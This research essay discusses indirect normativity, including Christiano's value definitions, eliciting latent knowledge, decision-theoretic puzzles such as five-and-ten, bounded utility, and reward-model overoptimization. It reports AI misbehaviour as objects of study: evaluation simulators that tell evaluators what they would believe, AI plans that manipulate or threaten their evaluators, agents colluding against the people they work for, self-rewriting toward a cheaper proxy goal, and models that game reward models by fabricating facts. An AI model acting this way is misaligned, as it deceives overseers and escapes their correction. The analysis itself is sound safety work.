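One critic worried that the chain could lead to people in futures that the AI considers very unlikely. An AI that seeks power needs to predict only likely futures, so it might be unable to predict how someone in a strange, improbable future would think. Christiano replied that the delegates should be very similar to the people who will actually exist, and ideally indistinguishable from them. He was wary of very alien people, partly because they would be hard for the AI to reason about and might behave strangely.

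The critic also asked how the AI could get H_limit's opinion about a present-day decision, since H_limit would be busy with their own life. The AI could imagine copying them into a virtual environment and explaining the user's situation, but the copy would know that it was not in the real world, which was one of Christiano's objections to T.

Christiano answered that the AI should ask people only about their own future. Suppose a later delegate wants to build a city, and the AI has not acquired the resources to help. The AI then "backs up" and looks for an earlier action that would have led to a world where it could give people what they want. The delegate doesn't know about this and has only said what they want, without comparing their world with any other.

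Christiano did not think the purest version of this could work. The delegate might become wiser and realize that something in their past was bad. If they report it, the AI will choose a different action today and the delegate's world will never exist, so a selfish delegate might claim to be satisfied. Christiano thought almost any approach would have a similar difficulty if the regret were about people's own early deliberation. He saw a more distinctive problem in cases where the AI behaves badly early on and the people who discover this would rather keep their world than undo the mistake.

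The same preference could remove the AI's reason to acquire resources for people. If delegates approve of whatever world they recognize as theirs, a world in which the AI has gained nothing for them scores as well as any other. The AI might also find it easier to make people content with less than to obtain what they want. To prevent this, the report has people in one possible future judge a different one, so that making a world's inhabitants easier to please does not improve that world's score. Christiano saw no way to restore the AI's incentive to acquire resources without giving up this protection, and left the problem open.

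The 2012 definition was safer in this respect. H comes from recordings made before the AI starts running, so the AI cannot change U by manipulating the people around it, and doing so would only make its evidence about U less reliable.

### Getting honest predictions

The 2021 definition is of little use unless someone solves ELK, because a human simulator would describe whatever future looks best to the user. When it announced the report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) identified the core difficulty as learning to translate between the AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC held a contest for solutions in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Most proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

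A theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the AI considers most probable. They compare an honest AI with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. This generalizes the human simulator, since the evaluator need not be a person.

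Suppose an engineer trains an AI to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and labels every training example correctly. An honest AI and an evaluation simulator would give the same answers throughout training, so they would earn the same rewards. If they later receive code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to detect, the honest AI will report the flaw and the simulator will call the code correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the simulator if it does not favour one capable AI over another and the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI will be a simulator.

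The delegation chain would meet the condition about mistakes outside training. An evaluator can check a prediction about tomorrow's user by waiting a day, but cannot check what H_limit would say or what anyone would have said in a future that never happens. So the AI could learn to give accurate answers about tomorrow and merely believable ones about everything later.

The theorem does not show that an evaluation simulator is the likely result, and it does not rule out training methods that inspect the AI's internal workings or favour honest answers for some other reason. But *Eliciting latent knowledge* had already considered penalties for complexity and computing time, and gave reasons to expect both to fail. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which leaves out the translation problem that ARC considered central. They also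 assume that every agent makes the best possible use of what it knows, so the theorem does not cover an AI whose advantage comes from more computation, as it would in estimating U.

Researchers are still proposing ways around the problem. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests writing "X is true" and "someone says X" in different formats, so that users can ask the predictor about X itself rather than what a human would say about it. The paper acknowledges that the predictor might have beliefs it cannot put into words, but argues that this alone would not give it a reason to try to influence events.

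*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from evidence that language models often contain relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. During training, researchers tell the model how good the oversight is, using examples across a range of quality. In use, the model has to answer as if an ideal evaluator will judge its answer. This requires an extrapolation much like the one from ordinary people to the person in T. Researchers can test the first part of this extrapolation by withholding their best evaluators' judgments during training and checking whether the model predicts them, but they can't test the rest this way because they have no judgments from H_limit.

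## Choosing actions when mathematics fixes the goal

An agent with good beliefs about its goal still needs a rule for choosing actions based on them, and the rule depends on what the value definition returns. Ku's program returns a utility function, which gives a value to every way the world could turn out, so the agent has to predict what each action would lead to. QACI returns a score for every action, and the agent only has to estimate these scores because whoever wrote them has already considered the consequences. Christiano's 2012 definition takes no input and returns one number, U.

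Because the goal is a single number, U, the designer doesn't have to specify what a possible world is. But the definition of U doesn't take an action as an input, so it isn't obvious how the agent's actions could affect U.

### How an action can matter to a fixed number

The agent can't change U any more than it can change the number of primes below N. But the agent is itself a program, A, and what A outputs in a given situation is also a mathematical fact. The two facts are connected if the person in T takes A into account. For example, the person might search simulated worlds for one like ours, find the AI in it, and watch what it does. They might submit 0.9 if the AI cures diseases and 0.3 if it covers the planet with useless factories. Then

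U = 0.9 if A() = cures, and U = 0.3 if A() = factories,

where A() is the output of A. While the agent is deliberating, it knows neither A() nor U, but it may know how they are related. It therefore chooses

the output a with the highest E[U | A() = a].

No signal passes from the agent to T, just as none passes between two calculators that show the same answer to the same sum. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) mention the idea that an agent has "logical control" over exact copies of itself. They leave open how that control should weaken when a copy is only approximate.

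The person might never find the AI, or might submit a number without looking for it. In either case, U would be the same whatever A outputs. If the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will find and judge it, its estimates for the two options differ by 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. The agent can still choose based on this difference, but a small error elsewhere in its estimates could reverse the choice.

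### The five-and-ten problem

To calculate E[U | A() = a], the agent needs conditional probabilities:

P(U = u | A() = a) = P(U = u and A() = a) / P(A() = a).

If the agent is certain that it won't output a, this is 0/0. An agent that knows its own code may well become certain of that, and the result can be worse than a failed calculation. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and keeps the one it takes. The agent spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

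This looks safe, because the $5 bill is worth less. But consider the statement

S: if A() = 5, the payoff is 5, and if A() = 10, the payoff is 0.

If the agent can find a proof of S, it will take the $5. The first half of S is then true, because the agent receives $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.

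According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, axioms that prove "if S is provable, then S is true" also prove S. S therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough will always take the $5. It turns down the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would pay nothing, which is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Further thought won't reveal a mistake, because every statement the agent has proved is true.

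The design is lopsided, since a proof can only lead to the $5. An agent without this bias could search proofs from shortest to longest until one gives both payoffs, then take the better option. In this simple world it would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the genuine proof gets longer when the world is harder to predict, while the spurious one hardly does. This is a problem for an agent pursuing U, because a genuine proof of what U would be for a given output might have to follow centuries of somebody's thinking in T, and a spurious one could easily be shorter.

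People rarely make this mistake, though they can imitate it in words. The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives a version in which someone reasons that they always choose the larger sum, so if they choose $5, then $5 must be more than $10. A person who knows they will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, but they still see that taking it would leave them with less money.

The agent needs a similar ability to consider what would follow from "A() = 10" even when that statement is mathematically false. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein argue that two standard formulations of decision theory are inadequate even as ideals for an AI to approximate, and they recommend research on such "logical counterfactuals". In a related paper, they discuss two attempts to build a decision theory on these counterfactuals, one using graphical models and the other proof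 search.

### Repairs and what they cost

Demski and Garrabrant explain why the possibility of hardware failure often doesn't help a real machine reason about its choices, even if it keeps the machine from being certain what it will do. An agent that nearly always takes the left path might believe it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then associate going right with being insane, and would keep going left for that reason alone. The agent's probabilities conditional on going right are well defined, but they describe what happens when its circuits are damaged, rather than what would happen if it went right with working circuits.

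Another repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes that action. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, it will never find such a proof, so it can't use one to derive S. But other evidence could make an agent practically certain of its choice without a proof. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time, so a brain scan would reveal the choice.

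Another option is to change the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can reason about its own beliefs, and it proposes two logics that avoid Löb's theorem. An agent using either one still needs a way to evaluate the actions it won't take.

An agent that uses logical induction, the market in mathematical sentences, can compare its expected payoff given that it takes the $5 with its expected payoff given that it takes the $10, without proving anything about either option. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows that this agent can also end up taking the $5 every time. This can happen if one trader starts with most of the money and makes conditional bets, which the market cancels if the condition turns out to be false. The trader bets that taking the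 $5 pays $5 and that taking the $10 pays nothing. The agent takes the $5, so the first bet is correct and the market cancels the second. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

The rich trader is a worst case, and it is hard to analyze how often the problem would arise without one. A participant in the discussion suggested requiring the market to always assign each action some minimum probability. That wouldn't be enough, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10.

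The agent can be designed to use forced exploration, taking each action with a small probability, such as 1 per cent, at moments it can't predict. Mistaken bets about the $10 then lose money, and the agent learns to take the $10 on nearly all other occasions. The drawback is that an agent with many decisions to make will sometimes take a disastrous action on purpose.

The agent may also learn the wrong lesson, because an action taken rarely and at random can have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might overlook a tiny random chance of theft but would never hire someone who steals as a policy. An applicant who learned only from random thefts would conclude that stealing is profitable.

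Exploration corrects an agent's beliefs about money because the agent sees how much it gets, but an agent pursuing U never sees U. If it tried building factories, the market would no longer cancel bets on the value of U in that case, but it couldn't settle them until somebody proved that value. A trader that made absurd bets about factories could therefore keep its money indefinitely. So exploration would make the conditional probabilities well defined without making them accurate.

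Even an agent with accurate conditional probabilities might want a different rule. In a card game that Demski and Garrabrant describe, Alice gets a high or low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. When her card is low, showing it seems best because she loses nothing. But if she always does that, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she commits in advance to never showing her card, Bob always answers ½ and she loses only 25 cents.

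Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that Alice would have committed to before seeing her card. This could matter for U, because the person in T may judge the AI's program by what it would do in many situations. But to apply the theory, the agent needs an earlier standpoint from which it could have foreseen all those situations. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that a logical inductor has no fixed prior to return to, and nobody knows how to combine its beliefs with updateless decision theory. An agent that sees the advantage of committing might rewrite its own decision rule, which would make its later behaviour harder for its designers to predict.

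### Influencing the hypothetical person

The AI can't reach the person in T through the people around it, but that person may run a copy of the AI, which can communicate with them. If the person reads the copy's plans before scoring them, a plan containing a persuasive argument for submitting 1, or a frightening threat, might score better than a good plan. An agent that chooses by E[U | A() = a] would then prefer the manipulative plan.

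A reader of Christiano's post worried that the AI would get the person to return a goal that was easy to maximize. The reader came to see this as a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the person returns.

Another reader replied that the AI can't influence a process that takes no input from it. The people inside the simulation have to keep a dangerous AI from getting in, the reverse of the usual worry about one getting out of its box. They should take no input from the AI, submit their answer blindly, and not run the AI in T. The reader did not regard this as an additional problem, because the people in the simulation would have to take the same care with any other dangerous program.

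Christiano answered that once the people in T are powerful enough, they will let the AI into T, because this is how they control it. They might want to test how it would behave under several possible goals, or they might choose a goal that doesn't describe human values but leads the AI to rewrite itself into a safe AI. In either case they would need to model the AI, and once they knew how to do so safely, they could drop the rule against input. The other reader still wanted a clear division, in which the AI has to influence the value it is maximizing but should not influence the researchers who define that value.

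This division is hard to maintain if the definition returns a single number, because a person who never considers the AI returns a number that doesn't depend on it. The person could write a scoring program without looking at the AI, then have the program run A and score the result. Nobody would read the AI's arguments, but the AI would still benefit from any output that the program overrates. If the definition instead returns a utility function or a score for every action, the people in T can finish without finding out what the AI does, though they might still want to test it before committing themselves.

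Using AI helpers for those tests creates a risk of collusion. *Math for AI safety* warns that AI agents that can read one another's code may collude against the people they work for, in ways people can't detect. Here, the helpers in T could read A, and A could reason about the helpers.

### Why the score has to be bounded

Christiano's U lies between 0 and 1. Other bounds would work as well, but without any bounds the agent's expected utility may be undefined. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considers an agent that assigns nonzero probability to every computable environment consistent with its observations. He proves that a computable utility function has well-defined expectations for such an agent if and only if the function is bounded.

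The reason is that short programs can describe enormous numbers. A four-state Turing machine that halts can run for at most 107 steps, and a five-state machine for at most 47,176,870. The fifth state takes about 11 more bits to describe, which divides the program's weight under the universal prior by about 2,400, but adding that state multiplies the longest run by about 440,000. If utility grows with the length of the run, the longer program contributes more to expected utility despite its lower weight. De Blanc shows that infinitely many hypotheses contribute at least 1 each in absolute value, so the sum does not converge.

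de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and values only what it perceives. If its utility is computable and has no upper limit, every policy has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined, and the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies.

The theorem does not apply to some uncomputable utility functions. De Blanc's example is an agent that values the Kolmogorov complexity of its perceptions, which is unbounded. Its expectation is finite if the prior gives each program in a list half the weight of the one before, because the complexity grows only logarithmically with a program's position in the list. Under the more usual prior, which gives a program of l bits a weight of 2^(−l), the expectation is infinite. A bounded utility function is a simpler solution. If the utility is a number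 between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a trillion can change the agent's estimate of it by at most one trillionth.

Utility functions over world histories need another rule, because some programs in the universal prior describe the beginning of a history and then produce nothing more. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies two ways to deal with these programs. It extends AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes its total reward under a universal prior, to other utility functions.

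The designer can treat the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies, and assign a utility to the unfinished history. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions in which later rewards count for less. One action gives a reward of 1 each time, and the other gives 2 but ends the history half the time. If the agent gets nothing after the end, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth ⅔.

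Alternatively, the agent can treat the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next and assume the worst continuation. This makes its expected utility slightly easier to approximate. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the agent has usually died when a program stops producing output.

### A button that can always wait

An agent with a bounded utility function can still end up waiting forever. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski considers an agent that gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. The agent can press the button on any day, so waiting one more day never seems to lower its utility, but if it waits every day, it gets −10.

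No program can compute this utility function from an endless record of days. Even if the agent has not pressed the button for a billion days, it might press it the next day, so a program that reads the record can never stop and report −10. The person in T would have the same problem if they watched a simulated world until the AI pressed the button. They might never submit an answer, in which case the default would apply.

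Waiting becomes attractive if pressing on day n scores n/(n + 1) and never pressing scores 0. Pressing then scores 0.5 on day 1, about 0.67 on day 2, and 0.9 on day 9. Each day scores higher than the one before, so there is no best day to press, and an agent that always waits for a better day never presses and scores 0.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists when the utility function is continuous, meaning that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Demski's function is not continuous. A history in which the agent presses on day one billion and a history in which it never presses are identical for almost a billion days, but their utilities differ by 20. Every computable utility function over histories is continuous, because a program must give its answer after reading only a finite part of the history.

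Doubt about its own future behaviour can stop the agent from putting off the press forever. If it always assigns a 5 per cent chance to never pressing, waiting is worth at most 0.95 in the changed version, and by day 20 pressing is worth more than that. But doubt about mathematics can have the opposite effect. Suppose pressing scores 0.01 until some machine M halts and 1 afterwards. If M never halts but the agent's axioms can't prove this, a logical inductor's probability for "M halts" might settle at 2 per cent. Waiting would then seem worth 0.02, more than the 0.01 for pressing now, so the agent would never press.

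### Preferences without a computable utility function

Demski uses the button to argue that an agent can have coherent preferences even if no computable function assigns utilities to complete worlds. He follows the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who assigned values directly to events, such as "the agent presses the button this week". An event doesn't have to describe the whole universe. The values only have to fit together. For two events E and F that can't both happen,

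V(E or F) = [P(E) · V(E) + P(F) · V(F)] / [P(E) + P(F)].

With the original scores of 10 and −10, an agent might start by assigning probability ½ to never pressing the button, ¼ to pressing it on day 1, ⅛ to day 2, and so on. Its expected utility is then 0. If it doesn't press on day 1, the probability that it ever will falls to ⅓ and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After three days without a press, the probability is 1/9 and the expected utility is about −7.8. These calculations are quick, although the utility function over complete histories is uncomputable. The agent also knows that pressing the button now guarantees 10, so it would press at once.

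A reviewer of the essay objected that the probabilities are not always easy to calculate. In the reviewer's example, somebody picks a program at random on the first day, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. Any number of days is easy to simulate, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and thought Demski had not yet shown that logical induction would fill the gaps in his proposal.

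In another exchange, a critic pointed out that the button doesn't require an uncomputable function if the only possibilities are "pressed at some time" and "never pressed". A two-entry table gives the utilities, and an agent that is pressing the button knows which entry applies. But the agent still needs a probability for "never pressed" if it decides to wait.

Demski says that an agent using logical induction could procrastinate forever when waiting has some real benefit. The agent would believe that it will eventually stop procrastinating, and this belief would be coherent but false. He considers this an alignment problem and asks what feedback could prevent it.

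Demski's argument is a reply to people who think a computable agent can't have an uncomputable goal, but it doesn't establish that the agent's preferences will match a particular definition of value. An agent that expects U to be 0.9 if it tortures people and 0.05 if it protects them could satisfy the formula above just as well as one with the opposite expectations. In Demski's approach the expectations are the agent's preferences, so they can't be wrong. A designer who has written down U wants the expectations to be right about U, and coherence alone doesn't ensure that. Logical induction also ties the expectations to what the axioms prove, but this connection is weak where a proof is too hard to find and may not exist where the axioms don't settle U's value.

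### Delegating the decision theory

Christiano proposed letting the hypothetical person deal with much of this. In *Indirect decision theory*, published on Arbital, he replaces the utility of a world with a score for an action:

U′(a) = the score that Christiano would give action a if he had reflected on it under ideal conditions.

The agent takes the action with the highest E[U′(a)]. The designer can then leave the meaning of "would happen" and the probability of each world to the person's reflection.

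This removes one source of the five-and-ten problem. Because U′(10) is a separate quantity, the agent can estimate it without assuming that it takes the $10, and being certain that it will take the $5 no longer leads to 0/0. The person still has to work out what would happen if the AI took the $10, but this is easier for them because, as Demski and Garrabrant observe, correct counterfactuals are easy to write down from outside a decision problem, where different agents can be swapped in and the results compared. However, the old difficulties could return if the person judges an action partly by what the AI actually does. In the security guard example, the person would also need to score whole policies, since a habit of theft looks different from a single theft.

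Christiano acknowledged that the reflection would have to be powerful enough to reveal the consequences of each action. He didn't think this was a serious obstacle, because the person only needs to be as wise as the AI. If an action has a good consequence that the AI can't anticipate, the AI can't choose it for that reason. He also thought that U′ might be easier to define than U, since judging a distant world might require people to change a great deal, while an action is "close to home".

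The AI still has to do the difficult calculations, because it can't predict how the person would judge an action without some idea of what the action leads to. Christiano accepted that no redefinition avoids this, but he hoped to avoid committing the AI in advance to a particular philosophical account of decisions that might be wrong.

Christiano's main reservation was about how an advanced AI would work internally. It probably wouldn't list every action and compare their scores, because it would also have to decide what to think about and for how long. Designers might find it much easier to organize all of the AI's parts around making the world better according to U than around choosing actions with a high U′. Christiano thought this was the best reason to study decision theory now, though he was not convinced that an AI couldn't do that research itself.

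## How estimates drift from the definition under optimization

An agent with a value definition can go wrong in three ways. The definition may not capture what its designers meant, for instance because the person in T becomes selfish. The agent's estimate may differ from the value the definition gives. Or the agent may not do what its estimate recommends, because it overlooks the best action or because something other than the estimate controls its behaviour. The second failure needs particular attention because the agent can make it worse by searching for good actions. Even if the estimate is accurate for most actions, it can be badly wrong about the one that looks best.

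### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Suppose an agent compares 1,000 actions. Their true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the agent's estimate of each value contains an independent error with the same distribution. (On Christiano's scale from 0 to 1, an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would work equally well.) The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate is about 4.6, but the expected true value of that action is only about 2.3.

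The agent doesn't overestimate actions in general. But an action with a very high estimate usually owes it partly to its value and partly to a lucky error. Here values and errors vary equally, so each contributes half. For an action with estimate s,

expected V = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where V is the true value, X is the error, both average 0, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula to describe the simplest case of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

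Choosing the highest estimate is still sensible. A random action has an expected value of 0, and an agent with perfect knowledge would get only 3.2. If the agent compares a million actions, the highest estimate rises to about 6.9 and the expected true value to about 3.4, so the agent does better on average even though the estimate exceeds the true value by more.

An agent that knows how the values and errors are distributed can avoid the disappointment by halving every estimate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a more general version. If each option's score is its expected true value given the available data, any rule that chooses from those data will on average obtain the value that the scores predict.

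The correction can also change the agent's choice. Suppose action A has an estimate of 4 with a typical error of 0.5, and action B has an estimate of 5 with a typical error of 2. The formula reduces A's estimate to 3.2 and B's to 1, so the agent should choose A instead of B.

### Calibration on the wrong cases

The agent can make this correction only if it knows how large its errors are, and a logically uncertain agent may not. Logical induction offers calibration only in the long run, and even estimates that are perfectly calibrated over a large set of claims can be miscalibrated for the few that the agent's search selects.

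Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 95 per cent to each of 10,000 claims of the form "the person in T would approve of plan n", and 9,500 of them are true. The agent then keeps only the 20 plans with the highest estimated value. An estimate is often high because the agent has misunderstood something about the plan, so 15 of those 20 might be among the 500 that the person would not approve of. The agent would expect the person to approve of 19 of the 20, but the person would approve of only five. A logical inductor's traders could correct this overconfidence only if proofs settled enough such claims, which may never happen.

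The same difficulty affects language models. Developers often train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores to improve another model's answers. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that this is vulnerable if the scores are accurate only for typical answers. It proposes subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

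cautious score = score − λ · uncertainty,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, a strange plan with an estimate of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.4 would score 0.55, and a familiar plan with an estimate of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.05 would score 0.75. This helps if the agent knows which plans it understands poorly. If it doesn't, a long enough search will find plans for which the estimate is too high and the uncertainty is too low.

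### When errors are rare and enormous

Drift is milder when errors follow a bell curve, because very large errors are extremely rare. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns.

Searching more actions can raise the agent's highest estimate while lowering the expected true value of the action it chooses. Suppose that true values follow the same bell curve as before, but that the agent overestimates every action by at least 1, and by more than x with probability 1/x³. Among 1,000 actions, the one with the highest estimate typically has an estimate of about 11 and an expected true value of about 0.4. Among a million actions, the highest estimate typically rises to about 110 and the expected true value falls to about 0.04.

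An estimate of 10 could come from a value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a value of 0 and an error of 10. With bell-curve errors, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because two moderately lucky draws are much more common than one extraordinary draw. With the heavy-tailed errors above, the value of 0 is about 17,000 times as likely as the value of 5. In that case, a very high estimate is evidence of a very large error and gives almost no information about the action's value.

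Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. If values and errors are independent, and the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the values, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] approaches E[V] as t grows.

Choosing only actions whose estimates exceed a threshold can become no better than choosing at random as the threshold rises. But if the errors have light enough tails and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value of the chosen actions grows without limit.

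Developers commonly penalize a language model for departing from its original behaviour during training, partly to keep its outputs among those the reward model scores accurately. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could behave almost exactly as before but occasionally produce an output that the reward model hugely overrates. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stayed close to zero.

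They also examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. One reward model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. However, light tails do not guarantee a good choice if errors depend on the true value. Suppose the agent makes large errors only about actions with true values between −1 and 1. These mediocre actions will then get the highest estimates, so the action it chooses will be worth at most about 1, however high its estimate.

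The theorem about heavy tails doesn't apply directly to Christiano's U. U lies between 0 and 1, so the agent can keep its estimates in that range too, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. But a bounded error can still lead the agent to choose a bad plan. Suppose the agent could consider 10,000 plans. It estimates 9,990 of them correctly, and none of these has a value above 0.8. It estimates the other ten at 0.95, although their true value is 0.1. The average error is less than 0.001, but an agent that examines every plan will choose one of those ten. An agent that examines 100 plans at random will miss all ten about 90% of the time.

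### Measurements on language models

The closest experiments replace human judgment with a reference model that researchers can consult as often as they like. Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the reference. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model's answers to score highly on the smaller models.

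The reference score first rose and then fell, while the score that they were optimizing kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the reference score followed

R = d · (α − β · d),

where α and β depend on the reward model and d measures how far the optimization has moved the answers from the original model's behaviour. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, generally allowed more optimization before the decline.

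The simple kind of selection error would have reduced the gain without reversing it, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the reward model's mistakes about answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar patterns with newer methods. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using a cheap AI judge to score its answers against written criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much, scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score rose to 72 per cent. On science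 questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak. Dropping a random selection of the criteria at each step slowed the decline but did not stop it.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal-reasoning model whose reward climbed during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and improved on only four. Its answers also became longer, cited more sources and used more legal language, which made them look more professional.

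In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues found that the reference score levelled off instead of falling. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in the optimized score had no counterpart in the reference score. They attribute the plateau to the penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. What the models learned depended on the reward model. Those trained against one reward model invented details about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, while those trained against another left most simple factual questions unanswered and usually explained how to look up the answer. Neither reward model checked facts, and the first happened to favour confident detail while the second favoured the appearance of diligence.

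Aouad and colleagues measured how much the best achievable result depends on the amount of data. They used a reference model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although growth with the logarithm itself fitted almost as well. If the gain were proportional to that square root, 500 times as much data would increase it by only about 40 per cent. In their theoretical model, the gain cannot exceed

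σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K limits how far the optimization may depart from the original behaviour, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given question. Beyond a certain point, only more information about the reference can help, and more optimization may do harm.

### Where the comparison breaks down

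In all these experiments, researchers can evaluate the reference. Yang and colleagues could see that their medical model was best around step 240, and a developer with the same measurements could keep that version. Designers of an agent that pursues U would see only the agent's estimate rising, and they could not tell from it whether U was also rising or had begun to fall.

The references are also far more accessible than U. They are neural networks that score an answer in moments, and the models that imitate them are often built in much the same way. Nobody has tried to imitate a reference that involves centuries of thought using only evidence about people who have thought for minutes or days. The errors would probably be at least as large as in these experiments. Gao and colleagues also point out that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the reference and what people want, so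 they measure only the kind of gap that exists between an estimate and a definition.

An agent that pursues U itself has an advantage over the language models in these experiments, because it has a reason to correct its estimate of U. The models were trained to raise a fixed score, and discovering that the score was wrong would not have changed their training. If the agent learned that the plans it rates highest tend to look worse on closer inspection, it would become more suspicious of them, because a high estimate does not help it if U is low.

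The agent would need evidence to do this, however. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Wolf and colleagues that repeated rounds of training with fresh human feedback reduce the problem, with diminishing gains, but the agent can't obtain fresh values of U. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, an agent with no comparisons (M = 0) can gain nothing by optimizing. The agent does have arguments about the definition and observations of ordinary people, which the model doesn't cover, but nobody knows how many comparisons such evidence is worth.

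### Trading the definition for something cheaper

Estimating U may require a great deal of thought for every decision. An agent that can rewrite itself, or build successors, might therefore write a quick scoring program, W, based on its current understanding of U, and pursue W instead. It would do so if

E[U | pursue W] > E[U | keep estimating U].

This can be a reasonable trade. People also follow simple rules because working out every case would take too long. The danger is that W preserves the mistakes the agent was making when it wrote the program, and the agent has no reason to correct them because it is no longer trying to make U high. From then on, all its searches will favor actions that W overrates.

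Suppose switching to W would score 0.9 if the agent's current view of U is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. If the agent instead keeps estimating U, it loses some speed but eventually discovers any mistake, and scores 0.85 either way. If it is 90 per cent confident in its current view, W's expected score is 0.82, so it should keep the original goal. If it is 99 per cent confident, W's expected score is 0.892, so it switches. Overconfidence therefore makes an agent more likely to give up its ability to discover its mistakes.

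A less drastic design would keep W for routine decisions and return to U for important or unfamiliar ones. The agent would still need a good way to recognize those decisions. If it used W to judge which ones mattered, errors in W could make it miss the decisions that most needed to be checked against U.

### What counts as a good approximation

So far, drift has meant a growing distance between an estimate and a true value, but it isn't obvious how to measure that distance. Kosoy, who developed the theory of optimal estimators, told Christiano in an online discussion that using an AI to predict the results of very long deliberation was worth exploring. But exact predictions might be infeasible, and Kosoy thought it was hard to say what would count as a valid approximation without first specifying the goal in some other way.

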